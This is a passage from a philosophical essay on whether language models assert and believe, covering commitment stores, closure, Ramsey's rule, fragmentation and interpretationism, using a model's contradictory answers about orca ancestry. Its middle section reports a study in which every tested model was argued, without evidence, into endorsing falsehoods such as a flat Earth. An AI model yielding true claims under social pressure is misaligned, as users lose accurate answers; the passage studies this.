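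Most philosophers conclude that a rule of inference can't function as just another premise. However many sentences Achilles adds to the tortoise's store, the conclusion won't be among them until the tortoise draws it. Premise 5 therefore has to be a rule for reading the store, which a listener applies whether or not the store's owner cooperates. Under that rule, the tortoise is committed to the conclusion but declines to acknowledge it. He is still in a better position than the model in the orca exchange, because he never denies the conclusion. This matters to evaluators because a model that agrees that "if all whales have such ancestors and the orca is a whale, then the orca has them" has only accepted another sentence, and it may still deny the instance.

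A speaker can also end her commitment by withdrawing the universal claim, though she was still committed until then. Suppose Nora says that all swans are white, Theo shows her a photograph of a black swan from Perth, and she takes the claim back. She has not contradicted herself, because she gave up the claim before she accepted the exception. But if Theo had already relied on her claim to bet money on the colour of the swans in Perth, he could fairly complain. She could admit that she was wrong, but she could not deny having told him anything about Perth. A speaker who withdraws her universal claims at every hard case and repeats them the next day isn't seriously claiming that they hold in all cases.

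Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that the rules of logic aren't rules for changing one's mind. A person who sees what follows from her beliefs may do better to give up one of them than to accept the conclusion. John MacFarlane, in a 2004 paper on whether logic is normative for thought, set out the principles that might connect logic with what people ought to believe, and a good deal depends on where the "ought" goes. Both wrote about belief, but the distinction carries over to assertion. Let S mean "the speaker stands by the claim that" and O mean "the speaker ought to see to it that". Under a narrow-scope principle, a speaker who stands by the universal claim and the membership premise ought to stand by the instance:

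[S(∀x (Fx → Gx)) ∧ S(Fa)] → O S(Ga)

Under a wide-scope principle, she ought only to avoid an impossible combination:

O ¬[S(∀x (Fx → Gx)) ∧ S(Fa) ∧ S(¬Ga)]

The tortoise breaks the narrow-scope principle but not the wide-scope one, since he never denies the conclusion. Suppose someone has asserted that all mushrooms are edible and that the death cap is a mushroom. The narrow-scope principle requires her to go on to say that the death cap is edible, which she should not do. The wide-scope principle allows her to take back the claim about all mushrooms instead. Her reason for choosing that option comes from what she knows about poisoning, not from logic.

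This doesn't refute the numbered argument, because its conclusion is about what Nora is committed to, not what she should say next. Until she withdraws one of her two claims about mushrooms, a listener may hold her to the claim that the death cap is edible, so she has a very good reason to withdraw one.

### Whether a model asserts anything

The argument applies to a language model only if the model can assert. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) gives three reasons to take that idea seriously. First, developers adjust chatbots to produce informative text and people use them to get it, so informing is arguably part of what the text is for. Second, chatbots appear to do different things with words, such as asking, quoting and storytelling, and researchers who complain about "hallucinations" object to falsehoods presented as fact, not to falsehoods in a short story. Third, chatbots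 do much of what listeners expect of someone who makes an assertion. They defend and explain their claims, usually avoid immediately contradicting them, and retract them when someone shows that they lack support. Hamblin's rules govern these same moves.

Critics reply that assertion takes more than saying the right things. A person who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone has asserted nothing. On various accounts, asserting it would require her to understand the sentence, be able to believe or disbelieve it, intend to say it, and keep track of what her listeners believe.

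Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, base their objection on the social side of assertion. They hold that an asserter must produce output whose function is to describe, and that those who deal with the asserter must be able to sanction it. A model that has only been pre-trained fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may fix that, but on their view the model still can't be sanctioned.

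As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, sanctions work only if listeners track a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People do track how reliable a chatbot is, and their ratings shape some models during training. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is good or bad for current systems. They compare these systems to a thermometer that has a complaints button and cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to its loss of credibility, but nobody would say it asserts the temperature.

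One could doubt that speakers must be open to sanction to make assertions, since a dying man who no longer needs his reputation can still assert who robbed the bank. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that things can still go badly for him, even if he will die before anyone can sanction him.

Williams and Bayne propose a middle position. A toddler who is asked what she did today might say "zoo!". She may understand the word only partly and have little idea of what her listener knows, yet she is doing something close to telling him where she went. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and argue that chatbots are capable of it too, with different strengths. A chatbot understands many words better than a toddler does, and it may also have states that work somewhat like beliefs. As evidence of such states, they cite a 2024 experiment on two LLaMA models by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns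 of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Marks and Tegmark made the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by shifting that activity.

Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object to the idea that assertion comes in degrees, because in their view one either asserts something or doesn't, as with a promise or a bet. Williams and Bayne themselves raise the worry that the self-cleaning thermometer might also count as a proto-asserter. But the thermometer has far less in common with a speaker than a chatbot does, since nobody can ask it for its reasons.

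Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that we describe a chatbot as playing a part. They give the example of twenty questions, where a person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot need not have settled on one. If a user regenerates the chatbot's final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, and each may fit all its earlier answers.

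*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar game with numbers. One player picks a target from a list, and the other, who knows only the range, asks questions about it. In one check, a language model serves as verifier. It reads only the questions and answers, and flags the first answer that conflicts with what the earlier answers jointly imply. The verifier keeps a commitment store in Brandom's style, because it counts consequences that the player never stated. Passing this check doesn't show that the player had any number in mind.

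A speaker who is playing a part can still be committed to what he says. An actor who shouts "Fire!" on stage warns nobody, because the audience knows it is watching a play. But an actor who plays a doctor at a real clinic, for patients who believe he is one, can't excuse his advice as a performance. Even if a chatbot only plays a part, people who ask it which vaccinations they need for a trip are more like those patients than the theatre audience, and companies offer chatbots for such questions.

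*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses follow-up questions to distinguish believing a claim from merely stating it. After a model makes a false or harmful claim, the user asks a question whose answer should depend on whether the model believes the claim. A grader then labels the reply as consistent with belief, inconsistent, a hedge or incoherent. An inconsistent reply is good evidence that the model stated the claim without believing it. A consistent reply is harder to interpret, because the museum guide and an actor who stayed in character would also answer consistently. It does show that the model is willing to accept a consequence of what it said.

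### Who would have to answer for the claim

Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays is responsible to that friend for the truth of the claim. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that chatbots produce what sound like assertions, but no one clearly has this responsibility to the user.

Several philosophers attribute the commitments made by a machine's claims to a person or company. Philip Nickel compares a machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour and is responsible for what she says. The comparison works well for a case that Green and Michel discuss, in which a police department uses a system to issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for every one. It works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, as Williams and Bayne point out, because usually no one has decided on or endorsed the particular answer.

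Löhr makes a similar objection with an imaginary assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning in its owner's home. The owner asks it to start the oven at six and comes home to a cold dinner. The company's technicians can check that the device works as designed, and the manual said that it would make mistakes while it learned. Löhr concludes that the company owes the owner no apology for this particular failure, and that we must either extend our notion of responsibility to the chatbot itself or admit that it doesn't really speak. This conclusion is too quick, because an organisation can answer for a claim it didn't control. Newspapers, for example, print corrections of errors that no editor foresaw. Löhr's example also depends on a device that its owner is still training. A company has less of an excuse when it finished training the model itself and could test it before release.

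If the chatbot does carry the commitment, we still have to say which part of it does. The weights are a poor candidate, because a speaker identified with them couldn't really take anything back. The weights stay the same when a model apologises and withdraws a claim, so the claim may well come back in the next conversation.

A single conversation can have a commitment store, because its text records what the model has said and withdrawn. But if each conversation is a separate speaker, as on Chalmers's view, each has its own store, and nobody has to resolve the clash over the orca. Unless the product carries notes between conversations, nothing that a persona such as Claude or ChatGPT withdraws in one affects what it says in another. This weakens the case for treating the persona as a compromise, even though people think of it as one character that they meet again and again.

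Of the four candidates, only the company persists from one day to the next and can fix a mistake. A customer who is told on Monday that all of an airline's tickets are refundable, and on Tuesday that hers isn't, therefore has a good practical reason to hold the company to both answers, even if no model ever asserts anything.

### Whether models keep to what they have said

Researchers can test whether models behave as the commitment requires, regardless of who holds it. Several recent studies are relevant, although none of them prompts a model for a universal claim and then for an instance of it.

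In their work on Moore's paradox in twelve models, Zheng and colleagues also asked which rule of assertion the models apply to other speakers. They described twelve situations in which the speaker, Robin, might be, and had each model rate how likely she was to say each of four sentences. They compared the ratings with several calculated speakers, of the form

P(u | s) ∝ A(s, u) / N(u)

Here u is a sentence and s is Robin's situation. A is 1 if the rule permits her to say the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. N is the number of situations in which the sentence is literally true, and dividing by it gives more informative sentences more weight. In a simpler version with four situations, Robin reads "The gate is closed" aloud from her notes although the gate is open. She may say the plain sentence, which is true in three situations, or add "but I don't believe that", which makes it true in only two.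 Both sentences are false, but the rule permits them because reading aloud doesn't commit her to their truth. Their weights are 1/3 and 1/2, so their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6.

The informative case for commitment is a glass skywalk. Robin has seen the inspection results and many safe crossings, but she can't shake the feeling that the glass will give way, and she believes it is unsafe. She may say that the skywalk is safe if people should assert what their evidence justifies, but not if they should assert only what they believe. The Qwen and Gemma models and Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed most with the belief rule. The K2 models agreed equally with both rules when they reasoned first. As in the rain example, nearly all the models accepted that Robin could say, against her evidence, that the skywalk is not safe. By the same rule, the museum guide should have told the children that whales never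 had ancestors on land. Most of these models therefore connect assertion with belief more closely than Hamblin did, or than Lackey does in her defence of selfless assertions.

The mismatch mentioned earlier, between these ratings and the models' answers about what could lie behind a sentence, grew when the models reasoned first. Without reasoning, models accepted 2 to 34% of the situations in which their own ratings ruled out the paradoxical sentence as possible explanations of it, depending on the model family. With reasoning on, they accepted 27 to 58%. Zheng and colleagues also examined 1,741 pieces of written reasoning and found none that went from Robin's evidence and belief to what she might assert. Written reasoning may not match the computation behind an answer, but here it agrees with the ratings.

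Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models keep their own claims under pressure. They used five claims that a sensible speaker would be slow to give up: that the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. After each model had rejected the corresponding falsehood, the researchers argued with it without offering evidence about the claim itself. They appealed to friendship, told the model that it only repeated its training data, exploited its earlier concessions, and criticised its way of arguing. Each model had five fresh conversations per claim, and it counted as giving in if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement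 in at least one.

The researchers got every model to give in. The October models typically took three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust were enough. Some of the February models resisted these appeals and gave in only after longer arguments about whether a model can know anything. A typical model first agreed that it could not independently check its own reasoning, then that it therefore could not reject any particular claim, and finally withdrew its original claim. Under the wide-scope principle, it had to give something up, but it could have rejected the bad inference and kept its claim about the shape of the Earth.

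These results show that the failure can happen, but they don't measure how often, because a model that gave in once in five conversations counts the same as one that gave in every time. Sokol and colleagues did not test people with the same script. They also describe the procedure in two ways. In one, a conversation stops as soon as the model gives in, and in the other, it always runs for twenty turns. Only conversations that continued after the model gave in could show whether it returned to its claim.

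Some prompts told the model to state the falsehood plainly and without caveats, which came close to dictating the answer. After GPT-4o wrote that the Earth is flat, it continued with "If the Earth is flat" and described how ships would fade into haze, which reads more like a story than a change of mind. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that were openly hypothetical, but they accept that a model might pretend without saying so.

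A model's position can also shift when nobody argues with it. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) reports that Grok-4 changed its stance on more than a quarter of political questions after 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy. The article attributes this to accumulated context, although it also calls the text training data. If the text was in the context, the conversation would contain no challenge or withdrawal to explain the change.

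Such shifts are hard to measure on questions with a right answer, because a model may change its answer simply by getting better or worse at the problem. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct and testing whether a model's choice stays consistent as the conversation grows. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on computer code and mathematical text did improve consistency, but models with that training also made more logical errors.

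## Whether believing a general claim includes believing its instances

If Nora says that all whales descend from land animals and that the orca is a whale, her listeners may hold her to the conclusion that orcas descend from land animals. Her commitment comes from what she said in public, so she can have it without believing the conclusion, since she may never have put the two claims together. The best-known formal theory of belief nevertheless implies that she believes it, along with everything else that follows from her beliefs.

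### Closure and logical omniscience

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out this theory in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). It starts from possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. A person's beliefs rule out some worlds and leave others open. If Nora believes that it is raining in Perth, for example, her beliefs rule out every world in which Perth is dry. With Bp for "Nora believes that p", the theory's definition is

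Bp if and only if p is true in every world that Nora's beliefs leave open

Closure follows from this definition:

If B(p → q) and Bp, then Bq

Nora believes both p → q and p, so both are true in every world that her beliefs leave open. By modus ponens, q is also true in all those worlds, so Nora believes q. Suppose p is the claim that the orca is a whale, and q is the claim that the orca has ancestors that lived on land. The general claim that all whales have such ancestors implies p → q in every world, provided that "the orca" names the same animals in all of them. So if Nora believes the general claim and p, she also believes the instance, q.

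The argument also applies to conclusions that take a million steps to reach. Anyone who knows the rules of chess would already have the right belief about whether White can force a win, even though nobody has worked it out. They would also believe every truth of logic, because those are true in all worlds. Philosophers call such a believer logically omniscient.

Contradictory beliefs cause a different problem. The three answers from the orca exchange were that all whales have land-living ancestors, that the orca is a whale, and that the orca has no such ancestors. No possible world makes all three true, so someone who believed them would leave no world open. The theory says she believes whatever is true in every world she leaves open. If there are no such worlds, every claim trivially meets that condition, so she would also believe that teapots are whales. Many logicians avoid this by requiring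 that at least one world stays open, but then nobody can believe all three answers. Either way, the theory can't describe a person who is confused about orcas and sensible about everything else.

One can still read the theory as a description of what follows from a person's beliefs, as Hintikka considered doing, or of what she ideally ought to believe. Even as an ideal, it is very hard to meet. Christopher Cherniak calculated in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that a computer using a truth table to check 138 independent beliefs for consistency would need longer than the age of the universe, even if it checked each line in the time that light takes to cross a proton.

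### Explicit belief and awareness

*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) separates explicit beliefs, which a person actually holds, from implicit beliefs, which are whatever must be true if the explicit ones are. Levesque models implicit belief with possible worlds, as Hintikka does. For explicit belief, Levesque replaces worlds with situations, which can be incomplete or incoherent. An incomplete situation may settle nothing about orcas, and an incoherent one may make it both true and false that the orca is a whale.

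Closure fails for explicit belief because of the incoherent situations. Levesque's logic treats p → q as "not-p or q". In a situation where p is both true and false, "not-p or q" is true whether or not q is. If Nora's explicit beliefs leave such a situation open, she can explicitly believe p and p → q without explicitly believing q. But she must still explicitly believe something weaker:

q ∨ (p ∧ ¬p)

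In words, either the orca has land-living ancestors or it both is and isn't a whale. So Nora can miss an obvious conclusion only if she leaves open that a contradiction is true. That is an odd thing to attribute to someone who just hasn't thought about the matter.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, keep Hintikka's theory for implicit belief and add a set of sentences that the person is aware of. With Ap for "Nora is aware of p" and Xp for "Nora explicitly believes p", they have

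Xp if and only if Bp and Ap

Suppose Nora knows that the narwhal is a whale but has never considered where its ancestors lived. In both logics she implicitly believes that they lived on land but may lack the explicit belief. In awareness logic, however, she gains the explicit belief as soon as somebody asks her the question, because the question makes her aware of the sentence. She doesn't have to infer anything. A logician can prevent this by counting Nora as aware of a sentence only once she has worked out that it follows, but then "awareness" is just another word for the reasoning that the logic was supposed to explain.

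Neither repair fits the orca exchange, because the model denied the instance when asked rather than overlooking it. If all three of its answers express explicit beliefs, there is no possible world in which they are all true, so both logics imply that the model implicitly believes everything.

### Ramsey's rule for judging cases

In *General Propositions and Causality*, which he wrote in 1929, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that many general beliefs are not beliefs in one large claim at all. The essay appeared after his death in *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (1931). Ramsey accepts that some general sentences are conjunctions. "Everyone in Cambridge voted" means that this resident voted, that one voted, and so on through a limited region. In a review in the same volume, he remarks that to believe "p and q" is simply to believe p and to believe q. On that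 view, anyone who thinks that one resident stayed at home doesn't believe that everyone voted. (The preface paradox, in which an author believes each sentence of her book but also expects it to contain a mistake, complicates the relation between believing the parts and believing the whole.)

Ramsey calls "All men are mortal", by contrast, a variable hypothetical. Nobody can write it out as a conjunction, he argues, because it covers people who don't exist yet. Nobody uses it as one either, since we apply it only to the few people we have reason to think about. He compares an ordinary belief to a map of the neighbourhood that we steer by. If we extended the map to infinity, we could no longer take it in, and our journey would be over before we needed the remote parts.

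For Ramsey, believing that all men are mortal consists of saying so and having the habit of believing each man one meets to be mortal. The sentence expresses a rule for judging, "If I meet an F, I shall regard it as a G". Such a habit applies to narwhals before Nora has thought about them, and she needs no separate belief about them, explicit or implicit, until the question comes up.

A person can reject such a rule without denying any instance of it. Ramsey lists people who have never considered whether all men are mortal, people who find it unproven, people who think that a certain type of man would be immortal if he existed, and people who are convinced that one particular man is immortal. Only the last group rejects an instance. So when a model doesn't affirm a general claim, an evaluator can't assume that it would deny a particular instance.

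If the habit is part of the belief, failing to believe an instance is evidence that a person lacks the general belief, and not just that she reasons badly. Suppose a man says that all dogs are dangerous but happily lets his children pet every dog in the park. On Ramsey's account, he doesn't fully believe what he says, because he lacks the habit of regarding the dogs he meets as dangerous.

This argument has limits. People can have a habit of locking the front door and still forget once or twice a year. The rule also begins "If I meet an F", so a person who mistakes an orca for a fish hasn't broken it. The model agreed that the orca is a whale, but in another conversation. It may not have treated the orca as a whale when it answered the question about ancestors, in which case its answer didn't test the habit.

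One might also worry that a rule can't be wrong if stating it only reports the speaker's habits. *Ryle on Hypotheticals* (2022) raises this issue, and its summary allows that Ramsey can account for disagreement. Two people who follow opposite rules will make opposite judgements about the next F, and one of them may turn out to be right.

### General beliefs as stored sentences

Many philosophers of mind instead think of a belief as a stored representation, something like a sentence, that a person can have without using. For example, a doctor might know that a patient must avoid all penicillins and that amoxicillin is a penicillin, but still prescribe amoxicillin at the end of a long shift. Most of us would say that she knew the rule and failed to apply it. When the pharmacist called, she would correct the prescription without learning anything new.

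Ramsey could say this doctor had a lapse in a good habit. The two views lead to different conclusions if she recites the rule perfectly but breaks it most of the time, because she may still have the sentence stored but no longer has the habit.

Researchers can look inside a language model for something that works like the stored sentence. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) did this with two older models, Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B. They gave the models false claims, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital. While a model reasoned, they copied its internal states into a separate run that continued the words "Sure, I'll tell you about", and checked whether the continuation mentioned Paris or New York. The more often an answer appeared, the more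 strongly they took the model to represent it. This measure predicted the final answer, and amplifying one of the representations changed the answer in 67 to 85% of attempts.

So these models have internal states that drive their answers, as the stored-representation view requires. But a state from which we can read "Paris" is more like a word than a sentence. The experiment covered only single facts and the meaning of pronouns, and didn't test for anything like a stored claim about all whales.

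### Dispositions, fragments and predictions

Like Ramsey, Eric Schwitzgebel identifies belief with what a person is ready to do, but he includes much more than judging instances. In *How in between cases of belief differ* (2015), he describes believing something as matching the typical believer's profile well enough, in outward behaviour and private reactions. A typical believer in the claim about whales would affirm it when asked, expect the earliest whale fossils to have legs, and feel surprised if they didn't.

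A person can fit the profile in some respects and not in others. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes someone who sincerely judges that all races are intellectually equal but tends to act as if her own were superior. He thinks it isn't quite right to say either that she believes in equality or that she doesn't. He argued earlier, in *In-Between Believing* (2001), that such cases are common and that degrees of belief don't capture them. Degrees of belief might fail in the whale case, for example, because someone who is 85% confident that whales have land-living ancestors will hesitate a little about every species, while someone who is firmly right about most species and firmly wrong about a few won't hesitate about any.

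Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, explains that Schwitzgebel calls his own account superficial because it identifies belief with a surface pattern of dispositions. Deep accounts identify belief with whatever causes that pattern. Schwitzgebel admits to a nagging worry that if a belief consists of being disposed to behave in certain ways, it isn't clear how beliefs could cause behaviour, as we ordinarily think they do.

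David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but not all three, just as with the answers about the orca. Lewis explained that his beliefs were in fragments. Each fragment was consistent and guided him in some situations, but no situation had required all of them.

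Robert Stalnaker uses fragments to defend the possible-worlds theory. Closure holds inside each fragment, but a person who believes p in one fragment and p → q in another need not believe q until she combines the two. On his account, deduction is this act of combining. Fagin and Halpern's paper includes a formal version in which the believer is like a society of minds, each with its own beliefs.

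Smolin and Wilder quote Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's definition of interpretationism, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Interpretationists therefore don't judge what a system believes by its surface profile or by how it stores information internally. Because the interpreter assumes the system is rational, she will look for a different belief that makes sense of an odd answer before she accepts that the system has contradicted itself.

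### The same model under each account

Suppose a model affirms that all whales have ancestors that lived on land. An evaluator asks it about twenty species, each in a new conversation. The model agrees every time that the species is a whale, but for three of them it denies that their ancestors lived on land. In one version, the three are always the orca, the long-finned pilot whale and the false killer whale, the only members of the dolphin family on the list. In the other, the three are different each time the evaluator repeats the test.

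| Account | It always misses the dolphin family | It misses a different three each time |
|---|---|---|
| Hintikka's closure | If the denials are sincere, it can't believe both the general claim and all the membership premises | It can believe the general claim only if the denials are slips |
| Ramsey's rule | It follows a narrower rule than the one it states | It has the habit, with lapses |
| Stored sentence | It may believe the general claim, with something blocking its use for this family | It believes the general claim and sometimes fails to apply it |
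| Dispositions | It is between believing and not believing | It fits the profile well enough to count as a believer for most purposes |
| Fragments | One fragment contains the general claim, and another guides its answers about this family | A poor fit, unless the fragments change with each conversation |
| Interpretationism | It believes the claim only about whales outside the dolphin family, if that predicts its answers better | It believes the general claim, because no exception predicts its answers better |

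The interpretationist's conclusions depend on how well each hypothesis predicts the answers, and a rough calculation makes the comparison clearer. Suppose any answer goes wrong by accident 5 times in 100. There are 21 answers to predict, one about whales in general and twenty about species. If the model believes the claim about all whales, 18 of its answers are as expected and 3 are accidents. If it believes the claim only about whales outside the dolphin family, 20 are as expected and the sole accident is its "yes" to the general question. The evidence then favours the narrower belief by a factor of

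(0.95²⁰ × 0.05) / (0.95¹⁸ × 0.05³) = (0.95 / 0.05)² = 361

An evaluator could calculate the same factor for any three species the model missed, but someone who picks the exceptions after seeing the answers should divide the factor by 1,140, the number of ways to choose three species from twenty. This leaves a factor of about 0.3, which slightly favours the claim about all whales. The dolphin family needs no such correction, because an evaluator could have thought of it in advance. An evaluator therefore can't tell what the model believes from a score of 17 out of 20 without also knowing whether the misses have something in common and whether they recur.

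### What people do with inconsistent beliefs

Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, tested whether people hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time. One set of questions has almost the same form as the orca example: do whales have hair, are whales mammals, and do all mammals have hair? Each of 500 participants answered one of four such sets. Some got the particular question first. Others got the questions in reverse order, with the particular question last, so that the relevant knowledge was fresh in their minds. In the first group, 20.5% gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% in the second. Anyone who answered "I don't know" counted as consistent.

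The participants then saw all their answers together and could change them. Those with inconsistent answers were much more likely to do so, and about 70% of the participants who revised changed an answer that was responsible for a conflict. Sommer and Lombrozo conclude that people correct inconsistencies when the conflicting beliefs are accessible at the same time. The difference between the two orders supports this. The revisions are weaker evidence, because nobody could revise without seeing the other answers, so we can't tell how many would have changed their minds anyway.

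Inconsistent answers don't always come from inconsistent beliefs, since a person may understand a question differently once she has seen the next one. In a second study, each of 274 participants answered one set like the one about whales and one ambiguous set, such as "Do all ducks lay eggs?", "Do male ducks lay eggs?" and "Are male ducks ducks?" Sommer and Lombrozo expected people to take "all ducks" to mean all species of duck, and only later to notice that the question might be about males. Of the participants who answered the ambiguous sets inconsistently, 87% blamed their interpretation of the question and 8% blamed their answers. For sets like the one about whales, the figures were 56% and 42%.

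People may find it more comfortable to blame a question than to admit a mistake, so 42% could be too low. By Sommer and Lombrozo's strict count, 8% of the sample gave inconsistent answers, chose to revise them and said the fault was in their answers. Not all of those cases involved a general claim and an instance. Another set of questions asked for the month in which officials certify the US presidential vote, the date of the storming of the Capitol, and the official event taking place there at the time.

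These results also raise a problem for fragmentation. If fragments are divided by topic, everything a person knows about whales and hair should be in the same fragment, and she should have noticed the conflict. If every belief has its own fragment, fragmentation explains nothing. Sommer and Lombrozo suggest that inconsistency is the default and needs no special explanation, because nobody can check all her beliefs against one another.

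These participants can correct themselves permanently once they notice a conflict, whereas a language model's correction normally lasts only until the conversation ends.

### Whether a model's beliefs ought to be consistent

Nora has a defect if her beliefs contradict each other, but a library doesn't have one if its books do. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask which of the two a language model resembles. They grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask what makes such a state correct. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with a daydream about being a head chef, even though it is false too. They hold that the internal states of a model that has only been through pre-training are like the daydream in this respect. There is nothing wrong with these states if they help to predict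 text, even if they are inaccurate, so they aren't beliefs.

This also means that such a model need not be consistent. It learns from text that is full of contradictions, unlike the world people learn from, which contains none. For example, some writers call the orca a whale, and others say it is a dolphin and not a whale. A model that reproduces both claims is doing what its developers trained it to do.

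When developers reward truthful answers in post-training, the model's internal states acquire the further function of being true, and contradictory states can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that norms of consistency apply to these models much as they apply to us. They admit that human raters can reward only answers they believe to be true, and that it is unclear how closely a belief must be connected to the truth.

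They also propose a way to measure a model's credence in a claim. One asks the model whether it is the case that p, and adds up the probabilities of all the ways it could agree, as(p), and of all the ways it could disagree, ds(p). The credence is

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model has a 60% chance of agreeing, a 20% chance of disagreeing and a 20% chance of declining to answer, its credence is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. This measures only the belief that the answers reveal, and it wouldn't work for a model that lies.

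The formula allows a model to have a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its denial. Hofweber and colleagues show what is wrong with this using an argument by James Joyce, in which each credence receives a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the truth. Whichever claim is true, the penalties add up to 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52. With a credence of 0.5 in each, the total would be 0.50 either way. A model that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to avoid the inconsistent credences.

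Even so, a contradiction doesn't prove that a model is irrational, because the model may have accurately learned inconsistent text. Distinguishing these explanations would require training a model on text whose consistency the experimenter controls. Some of the same researchers did this on a small scale in 2024. Their model's internal probabilities tracked how inconsistent its training text was, but the model fell far short of the ideal when they tried to change its beliefs.

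### Predicting a model's answers from one degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder's experiment with kidney patients, Werewolf players and social-science studies comes close to a direct test of interpretationism. They write z for the single number, between 0 and 1, that stands for the model's belief about a case, and predict its yes-or-no decisions with the formula

logit Pr(yes | z) = a + b · logit(z)

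Here logit(z) is the natural logarithm of z / (1 − z), and a and b are numbers the researchers fit to each type of question. With a = 2.2 and b = 2, for example, a model that puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 50% recommends a test about 90% of the time, and one that puts it at 25% recommends a test about half the time. Since b must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without some such restriction, a single number would be meaningless because it could encode any behaviour.

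For the most capable of the nine models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions were accurate even when the formula had been fitted to other domains and other ways of asking. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve them. Asking one of these models directly for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full procedure. Weaker models were much less predictable, and some needed higher confidence to act when the question was framed as a bet.

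Smolin and Wilder also examined whether the belief belongs to the model or to the conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers on a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A belief inferred from one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers after another, but usually less well. Both the model and the conversation therefore matter, which lends some support to the idea that separate conversations can act as fragments of one believer.

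Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that models have beliefs. A more important limit for general claims is that each z is a degree of belief about one yes-or-no matter, such as whether a particular player is the werewolf, and none of the questions was about all things of a kind. To test a general belief in the same way, an experimenter would have to infer z from how a model uses the claim about all whales and check how well that z predicts the model's use of the claim about the orca.

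## What reports of a general belief say about particular things

Suppose an evaluator has concluded from a model's answers that it believes the claim about all whales. She writes, "The model believes that every whale has ancestors that lived on land." A colleague who edits her report changes this to "Of every whale, the model believes that it has ancestors that lived on land." He thinks he has changed only the style. With B for "the model believes that", F for being a whale and G for having such ancestors, the two sentences are

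B(∀x (Fx → Gx))

∀x (Fx → B(Gx))

The evaluator has written a de dicto report. She says that the model accepts a whole claim, and she states the claim in terms the model would accept. Her colleague has written a de re report, in which he attributes to the model a belief about each of the world's whales, however the model thinks of it.

Suppose a whale calf was born this morning south of Tasmania and nobody has seen it. No text mentions this calf, and the model has no way of thinking about it in particular. The model therefore has no belief about this whale, so the colleague's sentence is false. The evaluator's sentence may still be true, because a person or a model can believe a general claim without having a separate thought about each thing it covers.

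Someone can also believe something of each member of a group without believing the general claim. A teacher has three pupils in her class, Ana, Ben and Cem, and believes of each that they passed. But she doesn't believe that every pupil in the class passed, because she wrongly thinks there is a fourth pupil, who failed.

### Believing in spies and suspecting someone

Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, introduced the distinction with hunters. "Ernest is hunting lions" usually means that any lion will do, but it could mean that he is after one particular lion, such as a stray from a circus. Spanish marks a similar difference with the mood of the verb. Someone who is looking for "un perro que habla" has a certain talking dog in mind, while someone who is looking for "un perro que hable" would take any dog that talks. Quine calls the reading without a particular object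 notional and the reading with one relational. For Ralph's beliefs about spies, the two readings are

B(∃x (x is a spy))

∃x B(x is a spy)

Like most of us, Ralph believes that there are spies, so the notional report is true. The relational report is true only if he suspects a particular person of being a spy.

Quine used a story to show why he thought the relational formula was dubious as it stands. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in suspicious circumstances and believes he is a spy. Ralph has also once seen a grey-haired man at the beach, whom he takes to be a pillar of the community and no spy. He doesn't know that they are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. In the relational formula, x stands for the man himself under no particular description, so we have to decide, without mentioning the hat or the beach, whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy.

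Quine's solution is to treat relational belief as a relation among a believer, a property and an object. Ralph believes Ortcutt to have the property of being a spy, and this is true whatever we call Ortcutt. Ralph also believes him to have the property of not being a spy. Quine accepts both reports but denies that we thereby accuse Ralph of contradicting himself. To do that, we would have to report that Ralph believes Ortcutt both to be and not to be a spy, which doesn't follow from the other two reports.

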